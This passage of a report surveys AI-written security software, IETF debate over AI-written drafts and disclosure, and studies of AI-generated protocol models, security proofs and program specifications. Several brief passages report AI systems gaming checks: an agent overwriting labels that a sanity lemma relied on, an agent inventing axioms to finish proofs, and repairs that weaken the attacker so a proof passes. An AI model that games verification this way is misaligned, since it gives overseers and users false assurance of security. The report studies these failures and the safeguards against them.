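Neither account makes clear whether Goose or Dorsey designed the identity system. Dorsey said that the basic functions "worked within a day" but that the security was "in no way robust or thought through enough". He does not blame the assistant in the remarks Trail of Bits quotes.

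In *Jack Dorsey's Vibe Coding Tips*, a post on Block's engineering blog, an engineer who watched Dorsey build a feature for Goose advises programmers to "resist the urge to peek at the output before submitting". The advice is the engineer's own summary, and the post is about a different project from Bitchat. If Dorsey built Bitchat the same way, perhaps nobody read its security code before the launch.

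### AI-written drafts at the IETF

A flaw in a standard can spread further than a flaw in one product, because many programmers may follow the same document. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the RFCs that define OAuth and much of the internet. Proposals start as Internet-Drafts. Volunteers in working groups discuss these drafts, largely by email, and some drafts later become RFCs.

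On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained on the IETF's general mailing list that a couple of working groups were receiving AI-written messages that seemed badly thought through. When other members pointed out misunderstandings, oddly polite replies either acknowledged them or denied that there was a problem. Hilliard accepted that AI has good uses, such as helping people who struggle with English. His main worry was that a sender can produce such a message in seconds, while volunteers need much longer to deal with it. Moriarty (2026), in *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, described the same problem in teaching, where AI-written assignments that the student has not read take much longer to mark.

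In the same thread, Snijders (2026) also described AI-written drafts that received AI-written reviews from supposedly different people, with little substance in either. He called everything of this kind he had seen so far "absolute garbage". If working groups counted such reviews as scrutiny, a draft could appear to have passed expert review when no expert had read it.

Rob Wilton gave a more favourable example. AI had written most of a draft he had recently submitted, and he thought the result was probably much better than his own first attempt would have been. He had reviewed and improved the text, and had told the people he asked for comments that it was mostly AI-generated. The draft gave guidelines rather than defining a protocol, so it is weak evidence of how well AI writes security rules. Wilton expected people who sent rubbish to lose their colleagues' respect, but Snijders replied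 that this had no real consequences.

Brian Carpenter (2026) suggested using AI to check designs for problems such as race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which events happen. In February, he thought the tools were not quite ready but soon would be.

#### Whether to require disclosure

Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose the use of AI in IETF drafts, though probably not in emails. Cheng Li (2026) agreed, and disliked reading AI-generated documents that no person had checked. John Levine, posting as johnl (2026), expected people who submit the worst drafts to lie. He thought some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others might work for an employer who pays a bonus for publishing an RFC. Levine did not oppose asking for disclosure, but wanted the IETF to prepare for people who ignored the rule.

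Deciding what authors should disclose is also hard. Huitema (2026) described several ways people write with AI: they refine a prompt many times until the text is acceptable, ask a model to improve their own draft, or accept or reject suggested endings for each sentence. Huitema doubted that "AI generated" was a useful label for all of these, and preferred to ask directly about copyright and plagiarism. Michael Richardson thought the safest course was to decline AI help, but Carpenter could not see how the IETF could do more than ask contributors to declare it.

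A declaration might help with copyright or warn readers to expect careless work, but it would not show whether an author had checked the protocol for known flaws. Wilton's disclosure was more useful because he also said that he had reviewed the text and that it needed more work.

Other standards bodies have had similar arguments. In a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, Kolarik (2026) complained on 13 February that AI-generated replies were flooding the mailing list. Kolarik used language models for proofreading, but objected to people using them to write entire responses.

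#### Farrell and Feng's draft

Farrell and Feng (2026) argued about one such message and turned their discussion into an Internet-Draft, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, revised in August 2026. They cover emails, slides and online comments. They leave out the text of drafts and RFCs because additional intellectual-property rules apply to it, but note that some of the same problems arise there.

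Stephen Farrell, who wrote the section on readers' concerns, worries more about the lack of uncertainty in AI-written messages than about their style. People who use AI tools seem not to ask what others mean. He suspects the tool picks a likely meaning and treats it as settled, which can lead to serious misunderstandings. Since readers can't tell how much of a message reflects the sender's thinking, he thinks it is rational to ignore messages that seem to come largely from AI.

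Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, describes a more careful use of AI. He reads the original messages and decides what he thinks before an AI assistant drafts his reply in English. He then checks whether the draft expresses his view, because AI text often hedges more than he would, and he takes responsibility for whatever he sends.

Feng's check is also useful for protocol documents, where a small change in wording can turn a requirement into a suggestion. But it catches only departures from what the writer intended, so someone who forgot a safeguard could compare the text with their intentions and find nothing wrong.

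The two authors tentatively recommend forming a position before using AI and being open about how one used it. They are more confident that the IETF needs guidelines. They still disagree about whether it would be good or bad if AI-written messages became impossible to recognise. Some commenters on their first version thought a ban would not work, and one feared that compulsory declarations would become as routine as cookie notices.

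None of Farrell, Feng, Snijders or Wilton gives a count of security flaws in AI-written protocol documents. Their disagreement about quality rests on the examples each has seen. To measure the difference, researchers would need drafts whose use of AI is known, along with comparable drafts by people, since early human-written proposals also contain mistakes. A disclosure rule could help researchers collect these drafts. But if Levine is right that people who submit the worst drafts would lie about using AI, the sample would make AI-written drafts look better than they are.

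### What single cases can establish

The software cases show that a documented weakness can reach the public through either the code or the design. Cloudflare's author had the right rule in mind, but the code did not enforce it in time. Bitchat's design did not properly connect people with their keys, so even a faithful implementation would have been unsafe. Expert review did not prevent the Cloudflare flaws, while Bitchat had no outside review before its release.

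These cases cannot show how often such failures happen. People examined Bitchat closely because Dorsey is famous, and Cloudflare's library because the company had published its prompts and made a bold claim about AI. AI-written libraries with no serious flaws, or with flaws nobody has found, attract much less attention.

Dividing the blame between the model and the people is also difficult. Cloudflare's commit history shows that Claude wrote the code for the slightly predictable tokens and that engineers chose the permissive browser settings. A missing check is harder to trace because nobody wrote it. Claude left it out or was never told to include it, the author forgot to make sure it was there, and no reviewer noticed in time. The author accepted responsibility, but he might also have forgotten the check if he had written the library by hand.

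## Protocol models and security proofs written by AI

Specialists look for design flaws like Bitchat's by building a formal model of a protocol and trying to prove it is secure, usually with a computer's help. AI systems can now write these models from ordinary prose, and some also write the proofs.

A security proof shows that a protocol has a particular property against an attacker with stated powers, under stated assumptions about the cryptography and the participants. Changing the protocol, property, attacker or assumptions produces a different claim, which may be false.

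In a symbolic protocol model, an attacker can read an encrypted message only with the right key. The standard attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983, controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay messages. Computational proofs allow for imperfect encryption and put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Their guarantees are stronger, but they are harder to automate.

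### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Needham and Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people, here Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over a network. If each already has the other's public key, it takes three messages:

1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice} encrypted for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb} encrypted for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb} encrypted for Bob

Na and Nb are nonces that Alice and Bob choose at random. Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Bob concludes the same about Alice when Nb comes back.

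Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, presented a formal logic for working out what each participant in such a protocol is entitled to believe. One of its principles is that a reply that depends on a fresh number must be recent. They used the logic to find a weakness in the longer version of this protocol, where nothing guaranteed that the public keys were fresh. But they analysed only the beliefs of trustworthy parties and made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal".

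Lowe (1995), in *An Attack on the Needham−Schroeder Public-Key Authentication Protocol*, published an attack by a dishonest registered user. When Alice opens a session with this user, the user can exploit her honest replies to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice, without breaking any encryption. Alice never tried to contact Bob.

In a follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe analysed the protocol with a program that searches a small model for runs that violate a specification. The program confirmed that the protocol proves Bob's identity to Alice but found that it does not prove Alice's identity to Bob. Lowe fixed this by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice can see who wrote it. The program found no attack on the corrected version with one Alice and one Bob, and Lowe proved by hand that this extends to systems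 of any size.

Lowe noted that an "incorrect proof" of the original protocol had been published. It is debatable whether the protocol was broken or had been used outside its assumptions. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) points out that Needham and Schroeder never claimed security against a dishonest responder, but that nobody had warned against relying on it. In *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (2021), Paulson considers the view that this is not an attack, since Alice chose to talk to a cheat. On that view, though, Bob's guarantee depends on Alice being careful as well as honest, and Bob cannot know whom else she talks to. The same failure can occur when she contacts an honest user whose private key someone has stolen.

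Whether the protocol is judged secure therefore depends on a detail in the description of the attacker. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) explains that the protocol withstands an attacker who controls the whole network, but not one who is also a registered user. An AI system that translates a protocol into a formal model has to decide many such details, often from a description that omits them.

### From prose to a formal model

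Tamarin and ProVerif are two widely used tools for symbolic analysis. A Tamarin model represents a protocol as a set of rules. Each rule describes a step that a participant or the attacker can take, and may record an event. The security property is a formula about those events, known as a lemma. A lemma for secrecy might be

for all x and i: if Secret(x) occurs at time i, then there is no time j at which K(x) occurs

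where K(x) means that the attacker knows x. Tamarin either proves the lemma, finds a run that violates it, or fails to finish. Researchers have used it to analyse TLS 1.3, which secures web connections, as well as contactless card payments and 5G phone authentication, as Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *MASTA*.

Writing a model takes expertise in both the protocol and the verification tool. An AI system has to specify the messages, the attacker and the security property, then run the tool. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a model that runs normally but describes the wrong protocol or the wrong security property.

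#### Messages and checks

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, translate a protocol into a Tamarin model in two steps. A language model first fills in a structured form, the Protocol IR, with the protocol's messages, secrets, checks, attacker and properties. After a person reviews the form, the system generates the Tamarin model from it.

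One test case was KEMTLS, a variant of TLS. Its description says the server sends its certificate "in the same server-to-client flight" as its greeting. A flight is a batch of separate messages, but the language model merged the certificate and greeting into one message, which left the server's long-term public key unencrypted. In the real protocol, the server encrypts the certificate and sends it in a later message. Every item in the merged message appeared in the source text, so a search for unsupported details would not have revealed the mistake. However, the form flagged the related checks as doubtful, and a reviewer could then split the message in two.

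Two other models had more basic errors. In the model of EDHOC, a key-exchange protocol, a single process wrote both participants' messages. It made a signature and then checked it without receiving any message from the network in between, so the attacker could not interfere at that point. In the model of SSH, a protocol for remote login, the server treated values it had created as if the client had sent them. The model also left out the exchange in which the user proves their identity.

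Mistakes can also make a sound protocol look broken. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CrypFormBench*, describe a model of the NAXOS protocol in which Grok-3 had added a step that sent the secret key over the network. The tool correctly reported that the attacker could learn the key in this model.

#### The attacker

In the Protocol IR study, GPT-5.5's model of the Needham–Schroeder protocol kept all three encrypted messages. The experts' handwritten model also let honest users run many sessions and gave the attacker an explicit way to obtain their keys. GPT-5.5's model left out the repeated sessions and, in place of that way to obtain keys, published a single private key under the attacker's control. A proof in its model would therefore show less about the protocol's security with many users or stolen keys.

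A reader who compares only the messages can easily miss this difference, because they are nearly identical in the two models. In the study's simplest example, the AI-written model had exactly the same messages as the hand-written one but lacked the rules for repeated sessions and stolen keys.

#### The property

An AI-written protocol model may omit the security property that needs checking. In CrypFormBench, DeepSeek-R1 translated an insecure version of an ISO/IEC 9798 authentication protocol into another tool's language. The translation left out the steps for receiving messages and the security claims the tool was supposed to check, and the tool reported that the protocol was safe.

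A subtler error is to state a property too early in the protocol. An authentication lemma usually refers to an event such as "Bob accepts Alice". If the model records that event when a message arrives, before Bob has checked it, the lemma is about a decision that Bob has not yet made in the real protocol.

A property can also be true but too weak, like a weak specification of a program. Li and colleagues modelled GitHub Actions, a service that builds software automatically, and compared rules for deciding which built file to release. One rule required the file to come from the same run that had triggered the release. They used Tamarin to prove that the rule guaranteed this, but the run could still belong to an outsider's copy of the project. A stricter rule that also checked the project and branch prevented this. The researchers added a lemma to confirm that the stricter rule still allowed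 legitimate releases, because a system that releases nothing would also pass a safety test.

#### The tool run

Tamarin can prove almost any safety property of a protocol that never runs. If a mistake in the model stops Alice and Bob from exchanging a secret, the attacker cannot learn it, so the secrecy lemma is vacuously true. Modellers guard against this by adding a lemma that an honest run can finish.

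An AI system can break this safeguard as it works. In one run of MASTA, a system of three AI agents, the agent responsible for properties overwrote event labels that the extra lemma depended on. The agent that schedules the work detected the problem and sent the model back for repair.

Repairing a model until the tool accepts it is risky, because weakening the attacker is often an easy way to make a proof succeed. Li and colleagues therefore let their system repair syntax automatically but require a person to approve any change to the attacker, the checks or the property. An attack that Tamarin finds isn't necessarily a modelling error, so their system compares it with the attacks the reviewer expected.

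### How often the models are right

CrypFormBench, published in July 2026, contains 700 formal models of 677 cryptographic schemes, written in the languages of seven tools. The benchmark tested nine language models on explaining, writing, completing, translating and correcting these formal models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.7 out of 100 overall.

Writing a model from a description was among the hardest tasks. The tools could analyse only 15% of Claude's attempts and at most 7% of any other model's. Of Claude's analysable models, 62% led to the right verdict on whether the scheme was safe. Always answering "safe" would do almost as well if the analysable models had the same mix as the whole collection, in which 59% of the schemes are safe. Claude did much better at filling gaps in an existing model, where the tools could analyse 62% of its attempts and 93% of those led to the right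 verdict.

The scoring also let a model get the right verdict for the wrong reason, because a scheme counts as unsafe if it fails any of its properties. When Li and colleagues checked individual properties in two of the languages, accuracy fell most on the writing task.

These results are out of date as a measure of current ability. The Protocol IR study in September 2026 compared GPT-4o, one of the nine models, with newer models on 18 protocols.

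| Model | Protocols with a model Tamarin accepted | Protocols with all expected results | Reviewer's corrections per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 14 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 9 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 | 90.1 |

An expected result could be a proof or a known attack. GPT-5.5 did well by this measure with very little help, and the researchers judged 99.96% of the entries in its forms acceptable.

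A comparison with hand-written models was less favourable. Li and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if the generated and hand-written models contain exactly the same elements and falls when either has elements the other lacks. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 for the setup and origin of values, 0.66 for cryptographic operations, 0.56 for message structure and 0.48 for checks. On average, its models contained about half the checks in the hand-written ones.

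A low F1 score does not by itself prove that a model is wrong, because two good models can be organised differently. But the EDHOC and SSH models had clear errors, even though the study counts both protocols among GPT-5.5's 14 successes and the reviewer had made no corrections to either form. The 99.96% figure covers only the entries that GPT-5.5 wrote, so it does not count omissions. Some errors may also have arisen when the system turned the form into a Tamarin model, a step that nobody has proved correct.

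#### MASTA's test with deliberate flaws

MASTA, published in November 2026, does the whole translation without human review. One agent writes the rules, another writes the properties, and a third assigns work according to Tamarin's results. Xiao and colleagues compared it with three general coding agents on ten protocols, each of which had a prose description and an expert's reference model.

They also created 139 variants of the protocols. In 101 they changed the messages without harming security, and in 38 they introduced a flaw. The systems received each altered description and had to build a model from it. A system counted as detecting a flaw if Tamarin found a violation of at least one property the flaw was supposed to break. Timeouts and unusable models counted as misses.

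| System | Properties matching the reference | Verdict score | Deliberate flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA with Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The detection results are encouraging. If an AI system translates a protocol's description faithfully enough, Tamarin can find a flaw that the AI system did not recognise. The gap between MASTA and OpenCode, which both used the same language model, suggests that dividing the work helped.

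However, the detection score does not penalize false alarms. A model so badly written that every property failed would be counted as detecting every flaw. Xiao and colleagues argue that their other scores would expose such a model, but those scores are modest. The verdict score measures how well Tamarin's results on the generated models agree with its results on the reference models, and no system reached 0.60. In a smaller experiment on five of the protocols, MASTA detected every flaw with a verdict score of only 0.36.

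The verdict score probably understates the agreement, because it gives only partial credit for a proof much shorter than the expert's. A short proof can indicate a vacuous model, but it may also be legitimate. A clearer test would report how often the properties that a flaw is meant to break also fail in the model of the original protocol. Without that number, a score of 1.00 shows that MASTA rarely misses a flaw, but not that the flaws it reports are usually real.

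MASTA's models correctly included about 75% of the harmless changes, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about equally well. This suggests that some details are still missed or modeled incorrectly. Some of the protocols are also well known and have public Tamarin models, which the language models may have seen in training.

### ShannonProver

*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, July 2026) automates computational proofs. It works with EasyCrypt, a program that checks every step of a cryptographic proof.

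These proofs use games, small programs in which an attacker interacts with an encryption scheme and tries to win, for example by telling which of two messages was encrypted. The proof starts with the real scheme and replaces one part at a time with something simpler. For a sequence of games G₀ to Gₙ, it establishes that

|Pr[attacker wins G₀] − Pr[attacker wins Gₙ]| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

where each ε limits how much one replacement can change the attacker's chance of winning. In the last game, that chance is easy to calculate. If the replacements make little difference, the attacker can't do much better against the real scheme.

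A human expert writes the specification, which defines the scheme, the security property and the assumptions, and states the main theorem. ShannonProver chooses the intermediate games, writes the smaller lemmas that connect them and proves each one. If a lemma is too hard, ShannonProver can split it or change the plan. The expert's definitions and theorem stay locked, so the AI cannot make its task easier by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. This rules out the problem described earlier, where an agent invented axioms to finish its proofs. EasyCrypt also rechecks each finished file from scratch and rejects it if any step is missing.

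ShannonProver proved the security theorem for the authenticated encryption method ChaCha20-Poly1305 in about five hours for about $420. Ma and colleagues estimate that the original proof took experts a few months. Much of ShannonProver's performance comes from its underlying model, Anthropic's Opus 5, which completed the same proof in eight hours without ShannonProver. The older Opus 4.8 failed to complete the proof without ShannonProver.

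The system also proved three theorems about MEE-CBC, another way of combining encryption with authentication. They establish that it keeps messages confidential, that an attacker cannot forge a message, and that decryption returns the original message. Each proof took 23 to 41 minutes and used an existing verified library for part of the work. An expert had needed about a week for the new part of the original proof, and another week to extend the result to a model of the implementation.

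CMAC, a method for detecting changes to a message, was harder. Its original proof contains 333 statements. AI wrote proofs for 299 of them and five kept their existing proofs, but 29 remained unfinished, including the final security theorem. Some of the completed proofs also depend on statements that are still unproved in this version. The 304 finished statements save a lot of work, but they don't amount to a security proof of CMAC.

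### The theorem and the real system

AI can now prove major open theorems. "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. Both proofs have versions machine-checked in Lean. AI can therefore probably handle the mathematics in a typical security proof.

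A proof checker determines whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. In the case of VP ≠ VNP, the theorem is about mathematical objects that researchers defined decades ago, so there is little doubt about how to state it. A security theorem is about a model of a particular system, and a checker cannot determine whether the model matches that system. For example, it cannot determine whether dishonest users can register or whether the software checks the name in a message.

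Changing the statement can be a normal part of writing a proof. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) treats Lowe's attack as a reason to write assumptions down precisely. Formal work often reveals assumptions that a written proof left out. When experts formalised the proof for CMAC, they found small problems in the published argument and could not reproduce part of it. The theorem they proved gives a weaker limit on the attacker's chance of success than the published one.

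Ma and colleagues would like AI to help with specifications too, because experts often discover the right definitions only while working on the proof. To allow this, they would have to relax the separation that now stops their system from changing the theorem. An expert would then have to check each new version of the specification against the real system, because EasyCrypt would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

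## Verified programs whose specifications say too little

Verified programs have the same problem as verified protocols: a proof can be valid and still establish very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification has a single postcondition:

result ≥ 0

For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7. The verifier still accepts the method because the specification requires only that the result not be negative.

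A full specification for a method that finds the largest number in a non-empty list would require the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every number in it. Without the first requirement, the method could return 1,000 for [5, 3, 7] and still pass verification.

### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty and colleagues argue that researchers often report one verification rate when they should be asking three separate questions.

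| Question | How to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the verifier accept the program? | Run the verifier | Missing or weak postconditions |
| Does the proof refer to the stated specification? | Look for the specification's formulas in the program's postconditions | Formulas that are themselves too weak |
| Does the specification match the requirement? | Try the postcondition on right and wrong answers | Requirements that no test covers |

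The check for references works on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, when the specification and the code are in separate files. A program passes if at least one of its postconditions refers to a formula from the specification file. Without such a reference, the specification file could contain a correct definition of "largest number" that the proof never uses. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

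But the check looks only for a name. In the example, the method passes because its postcondition refers to a formula called MaxCorrect, even though MaxCorrect requires only that the result is not negative.

### 99.1% accepted, 1.9% tied to the specification

To measure the gap, the researchers reproduced a 2025 method by Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into another language, here Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and in two harder sets.

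| Problem set | Programs that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The prompt is a likely reason for these low figures. It included a worked example from the original method whose program has a list of expected results but no postcondition. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them when the program runs. Opus 4.7 mostly wrote programs of the same kind. Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as that they finish, but the prompt did not require a formal statement of what they compute. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way researchers report verification rather than the method they reproduced.

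The 1.9% doesn't measure correctness either, since 92.6% of all the HumanEval programs passed the standard tests. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one (80.2% against 94.2%), but only 86 programs had one, and the model may have added postconditions mainly to harder problems.

A missing reference also does not prove that a specification is empty. A method that doubles a number could have the precise postcondition "result = 2 × x" and still fail the check because it names no formula from the specification file. A postcondition naming a formula that is always true would pass. The finding that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition is firmer, because a proof without one establishes nothing general about the result.

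### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which requires every component to pass the reference check. They had it write Rust programs, then ran hidden tests on those whose components had all passed verification. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic exercises, 124 of 1,080 verified programs failed (11.48%). On one part of VeriContest, a set of competition problems, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

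A program that meets a correct specification should not fail a correct test, so some specifications probably did not match the requirement. But errors in the tests, or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, could also have caused failures. The researchers did not determine how many failures had each cause.

Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification when the code is correct. The other 1,316 VeriContest programs passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed separate checks of their preconditions and postconditions. If someone later introduced a mistake into one of the remaining 781 programs, the verifier might accept the new version too.

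### Soundness and completeness against a reference

Another way to judge a generated specification is to compare it with one that experts trust. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Rust programs whose contracts and proofs AI models wrote for the verifier Verus. It compares each contract with a reference contract for the same task.

A generated contract is sound if it accepts only input-output pairs that the reference accepts, and complete if it accepts every such pair. A contract that is both is equivalent to the reference.

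One task is to return the shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires a list of the right length but does not require it to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, it would allow the answer [9]. The contract is complete, because it accepts every right answer, but it is not sound, because it also accepts wrong ones.

For a function that should return the largest number in a list, the postcondition "result ≥ 0" is neither sound nor complete if the list can contain negative numbers. It is unsound because it accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7], and incomplete because it rejects −3, the right answer for [−5, −3].

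Wang and colleagues check the two properties by having Verus try to prove four implications. P and Q are the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are the reference precondition and postcondition.

Soundness: P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀

Completeness: P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q

If the generated postcondition Q implies the reference postcondition Q₀, the reference allows every output that the generated contract allows. If the reference precondition P₀ implies the generated precondition P, the generated contract covers every input that the reference covers. Otherwise, the contract may exclude difficult inputs and leave the program's behavior on them unspecified, which also makes the specification too weak.

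#### What the comparison found

Four AI workflows, using five models in total, produced 13,716 files for 762 tasks. The Verus verifier accepted 7,134 of these, and 7,081 of the accepted files contained the function that the task required. The researchers then looked for contracts that rule out nothing or exclude every input, tested each contract on examples of right and wrong behaviour, and compared it with the reference. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks.

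Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references. The rest were flagged, but some of them may still be good, because Verus can fail to prove a true implication and the comparison can fail over inputs that the precondition excludes. There was stronger evidence, usually an example that the contract handled wrongly, for 44.7% of the flagged programs, or about 24% of all accepted programs. The share of contracts that differed from their references was therefore probably between about a quarter and a little over half.

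Of the 7,081 programs, 104 (1.5%) had a completely empty contract, meaning a postcondition that rules out nothing or a precondition that excludes every input. These workflows asked for contracts, so the low figure supports the view that the prompt caused most of the missing postconditions in the HumanEval experiment.

In 42.5% of the programs that failed the comparison, Verus proved soundness but not completeness, which suggests that the generated contract may be stronger than the reference. In 15.9%, it proved completeness but not soundness, which suggests a weaker contract. The others were mixed or unclear.

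Acceptance rate alone is also a poor way to compare systems, because programs with loose contracts can be accepted. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had 77.0% of its programs accepted, compared with 73.4% for StarVerus, but about 13% of the AutoVerus postconditions ruled out nothing, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. GPT-4o is an old model as of late 2026, so newer models may write better contracts.

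#### Mistakes in the references

Some references were too weak for the comparison to be reliable. Of the 762 references, Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36. The most common kind, with 20 cases, was a missing guarantee. Because they reviewed only suspicious references, these numbers do not give a defect rate for all 762.

One defective reference described a function that finds the smallest number in an array but did not require the result to come from the array. The contracts of all 11 accepted programs for this task, from five models, included that requirement, so they failed the comparison for being too strong. After the researchers corrected the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it.

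### Other measurements

Of these 762 tasks, 450 came from the benchmark in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which had already reported weak specifications. The paper uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications for Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which language models had translated from other sources.

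The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. When a Dafny specification was weak, models correctly gave a trivial solution. The fault was in the benchmark, and people had written some of the weak specifications.

This audit covered at most about 125 solutions, so its percentages are approximate. It also included only tasks that a model had solved, and weak specifications are usually easier to satisfy, so the rate among all the benchmark's specifications may be lower than 9%.

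*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that weak specifications were the main problem. Six models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs. A specification passed only if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that it accepted every correct answer in a set averaging 756 per problem. Gemini then tried to prove that the specification also accepted any of ten wrong answers.

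Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate for specifications, 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, 1.22%. Many attempts failed because they were not valid Rocq code. But every specification that accepted all the correct answers also passed the check on wrong answers.

The low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs were. Specifications by human experts passed the test on correct answers only 30.49% of the time, so a score of 28.05% does not mean that the other 72% were wrong. The check on wrong answers was lenient because Gemini did not have to prove its judgement that a specification rejected a wrong answer. A weak specification could therefore pass if Gemini misjudged it.

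One specification was too strong rather than too weak. For the task of returning the first of the longest strings in a list, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that compiled but required 1 ≤ 0 for a list containing "a" twice. No program can meet that condition, so verification would fail, whereas a verifier gives no warning when a specification is too weak.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report the best results in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 the code of 110 short Dafny programs, along with tests of each program's results and comments describing the program. The models had to add the contracts and whatever else the proofs needed. They succeeded for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. The researchers compared the contracts by hand with those of experts and found that 96.4% were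 logically equivalent.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, HumanEval | Accepted programs whose proof refers to the specification | 1.9% |
| Vempaty and colleagues, Rust | Verified programs that fail hidden tests | 11.48% and 14.82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Accepted programs whose contract passes three checks | 42.3% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Weak specifications among solved tasks | About 9% |
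| Yang and colleagues | Specifications that pass tests on right and wrong answers | 1.22% to 28.05% |
| Faria and colleagues | Contracts equivalent to those of experts | 96.4% |

The range is wide partly because the studies count different things and partly because the models were tested under different conditions. Faria's models were given finished code and tests, and could retry after an error message. Some of the models in the Verus comparison were much older, and the HumanEval prompt showed a program with no postcondition.

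All these studies use general programming tasks, such as sorting a list or searching for a value. They measure how often programs are underspecified, not how often they have security flaws, so a 9% rate of weak specifications does not mean that 9% of verified programs are open to attack.

### Specifications that repeat a program's mistake

A specification can be detailed and still be useless if the model derived it from faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro had to write a specification from each problem's description and one of the programs, without being told whether the program was wrong.

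An incorrect program should fail verification if its specification matches the description. Some incorrect programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to rule out the wrong answers or because the model had written the program's mistake into it.

More elaborate prompts did not fully solve the problem, including one that had the model work out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone before seeing the code. A less formal method better predicted whether a program met its description. In it, a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in the program, then judges whether the program is correct.

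A specification that repeats a mistake in the code may be harder to catch than one that leaves something out, because it can be detailed and it matches what the program does. A reviewer has to compare it with the original requirement to see that both the specification and the code are wrong.

### Trying a postcondition on wrong answers

One way to test a postcondition is to check whether it accepts an answer known to be wrong. For the list [5, 3, 7], the answer 0 is wrong, but it satisfies the postcondition "result ≥ 0", so the postcondition is too weak. Post2Exe, from the VeriContest benchmark, automates this test by turning a postcondition into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe in their separate checks on the VeriContest programs.

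The VerusEval study by Wang and colleagues measured how many weak contracts such examples can expose. The researchers slightly changed contracts that had matched their references. Examples with wrong outputs caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions (80%), and examples with invalid inputs caught 46 of 62 weakened preconditions (74%). Because the changes were artificial, detection rates may differ for mistakes that models make on their own.

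Some changes went undetected because the invalid examples broke more than one condition. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition that a number N must be greater than zero. Every invalid example also broke another condition, such as the one requiring the array to have length N, so the weakened contract still rejected them all. An example that broke only the deleted condition would have exposed the change. The researchers therefore recommend that each invalid example break a different condition.

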